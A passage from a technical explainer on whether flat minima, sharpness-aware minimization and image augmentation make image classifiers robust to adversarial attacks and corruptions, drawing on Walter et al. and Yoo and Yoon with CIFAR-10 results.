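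Flatness can even indicate that an input is adversarial. Walter and colleagues used a single threshold on relative sharpness to tell adversarial examples from clean images with about 92% accuracy, a result they call preliminary. An attacker who knew about the threshold could stop closer to the decision boundary, where sharpness is higher, to avoid detection.

### Looking for flat minima without adversarial examples

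Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, trains on clean images but attacks the weights. It minimizes the largest loss within a radius ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) ].

Wei, Zhu and Zhang argued in 2023 that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) alone can improve adversarial robustness. Walter and colleagues cite their work, but conclude that optimizing for flatness has not been enough for strong robustness. SAM also has a theoretical link to adversarial training, but according to Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, that link covers only linear models with Gaussian data.

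A linear classifier shows how robustness to input changes resembles flatness in the weights and how the two differ. Let the score of the correct answer be wᵀx, so the classifier is wrong when the score is negative. An attack of length ε on the image lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖, while a weight change of length ρ lowers it by at most ρ‖x‖. If w and x both have length 1, the score is 1, and ε and ρ are both 0.5, either change can halve the score. If w is then made 10 times longer, the image attack can still halve the score, from 10 to 5, but the weight change can only lower it to 9.5. Larger weights therefore make the classifier flatter by SAM's measure without moving the decision boundary.

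Making the radius proportional to the size of the weights removes this loophole. With a radius of ρ‖w‖, the weight attack lowers the score by ρ‖w‖‖x‖, the same amount as an image attack with ε = ρ‖x‖. SAM and adversarial training are then equivalent for a linear classifier and a single image. With many images they differ, because SAM applies one weight perturbation to a whole batch, whereas adversarial training perturbs each image separately.

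Yoo and Yoon approach the question from the other side and ask whether training on altered images leads to flat minima. They approximate the network as linear in both the image and the weights. Any image change of length γ then has the same effect as some weight change of length at most

γ · (largest singular value of J_x) / (smallest singular value of J_θ),

where J_x and J_θ are the matrices of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the image and the weights. The more sensitive a network is to its input, the larger the flat region it would need in order to cover the same attack. Flatness within a fixed radius therefore can't guarantee robustness for a fixed budget.

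They also prove that image augmentation promotes flatness if it produces images in a whole neighbourhood of the original. But the theorem compares the least flat solution with augmentation to the least flat solution without it, and training may not find either one. It also assumes zero loss, which cross-entropy never reaches with finite weights.

Their experiments are more useful. They trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with five augmentation methods. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce at least some images very close to the original, while DeepAugment and StyleAugment, which use image-to-image networks, produce almost none. Lower is better in every column of the table, and the last two columns give error rates under PGD.

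| Training | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Low-pass filter sharpness | Local sharpness | Error, Euclidean limit | Error, limit per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added augmentation | 166.72 | 1.01 | 10.28 | 77.67% | 98.48% |
| AugMix | 116.70 | 0.52 | 7.42 | 70.68% | 99.57% |
| RandAugment | 113.68 | 0.46 | 7.32 | 76.30% | 99.86% |
| PixMix | 105.30 | 0.37 | 9.19 | 65.24% | 99.46% |
| DeepAugment | 66.89 | 0.71 | 11.13 | 91.07% | 100.00% |
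| StyleAugment | 122.76 | 1.14 | 19.84 | 91.13% | 99.97% |

Under the Euclidean limit, the three networks that are flatter than the baseline on all measures also have lower error. The rank correlation between sharpness and error is 0.89 for the low-pass filter measure, 0.77 for local sharpness and only 0.26 for the PAC-Bayes measure, by which DeepAugment is by far the flattest. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only six networks.

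Under the per-pixel limit, PGD fooled every network on more than 98% of the images, and the flatter networks did slightly worse than the baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix again gave flatter minima, but the networks' error under the Euclidean limit was 1 to 6 points higher than the baseline's. Yoo and Yoon did not test attacks stronger than PGD, and stronger attacks could only raise these error rates.

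The gains were much larger for common image corruptions, such as noise and blur. On CIFAR-10, PixMix cut the error on corrupted images from 30.54% to 10.57%. Corruptions don't follow the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a network can resist them and still be very sensitive to changes in a few directions. Even here, flatness may not be the cause, because augmentation trains the network directly on altered images.
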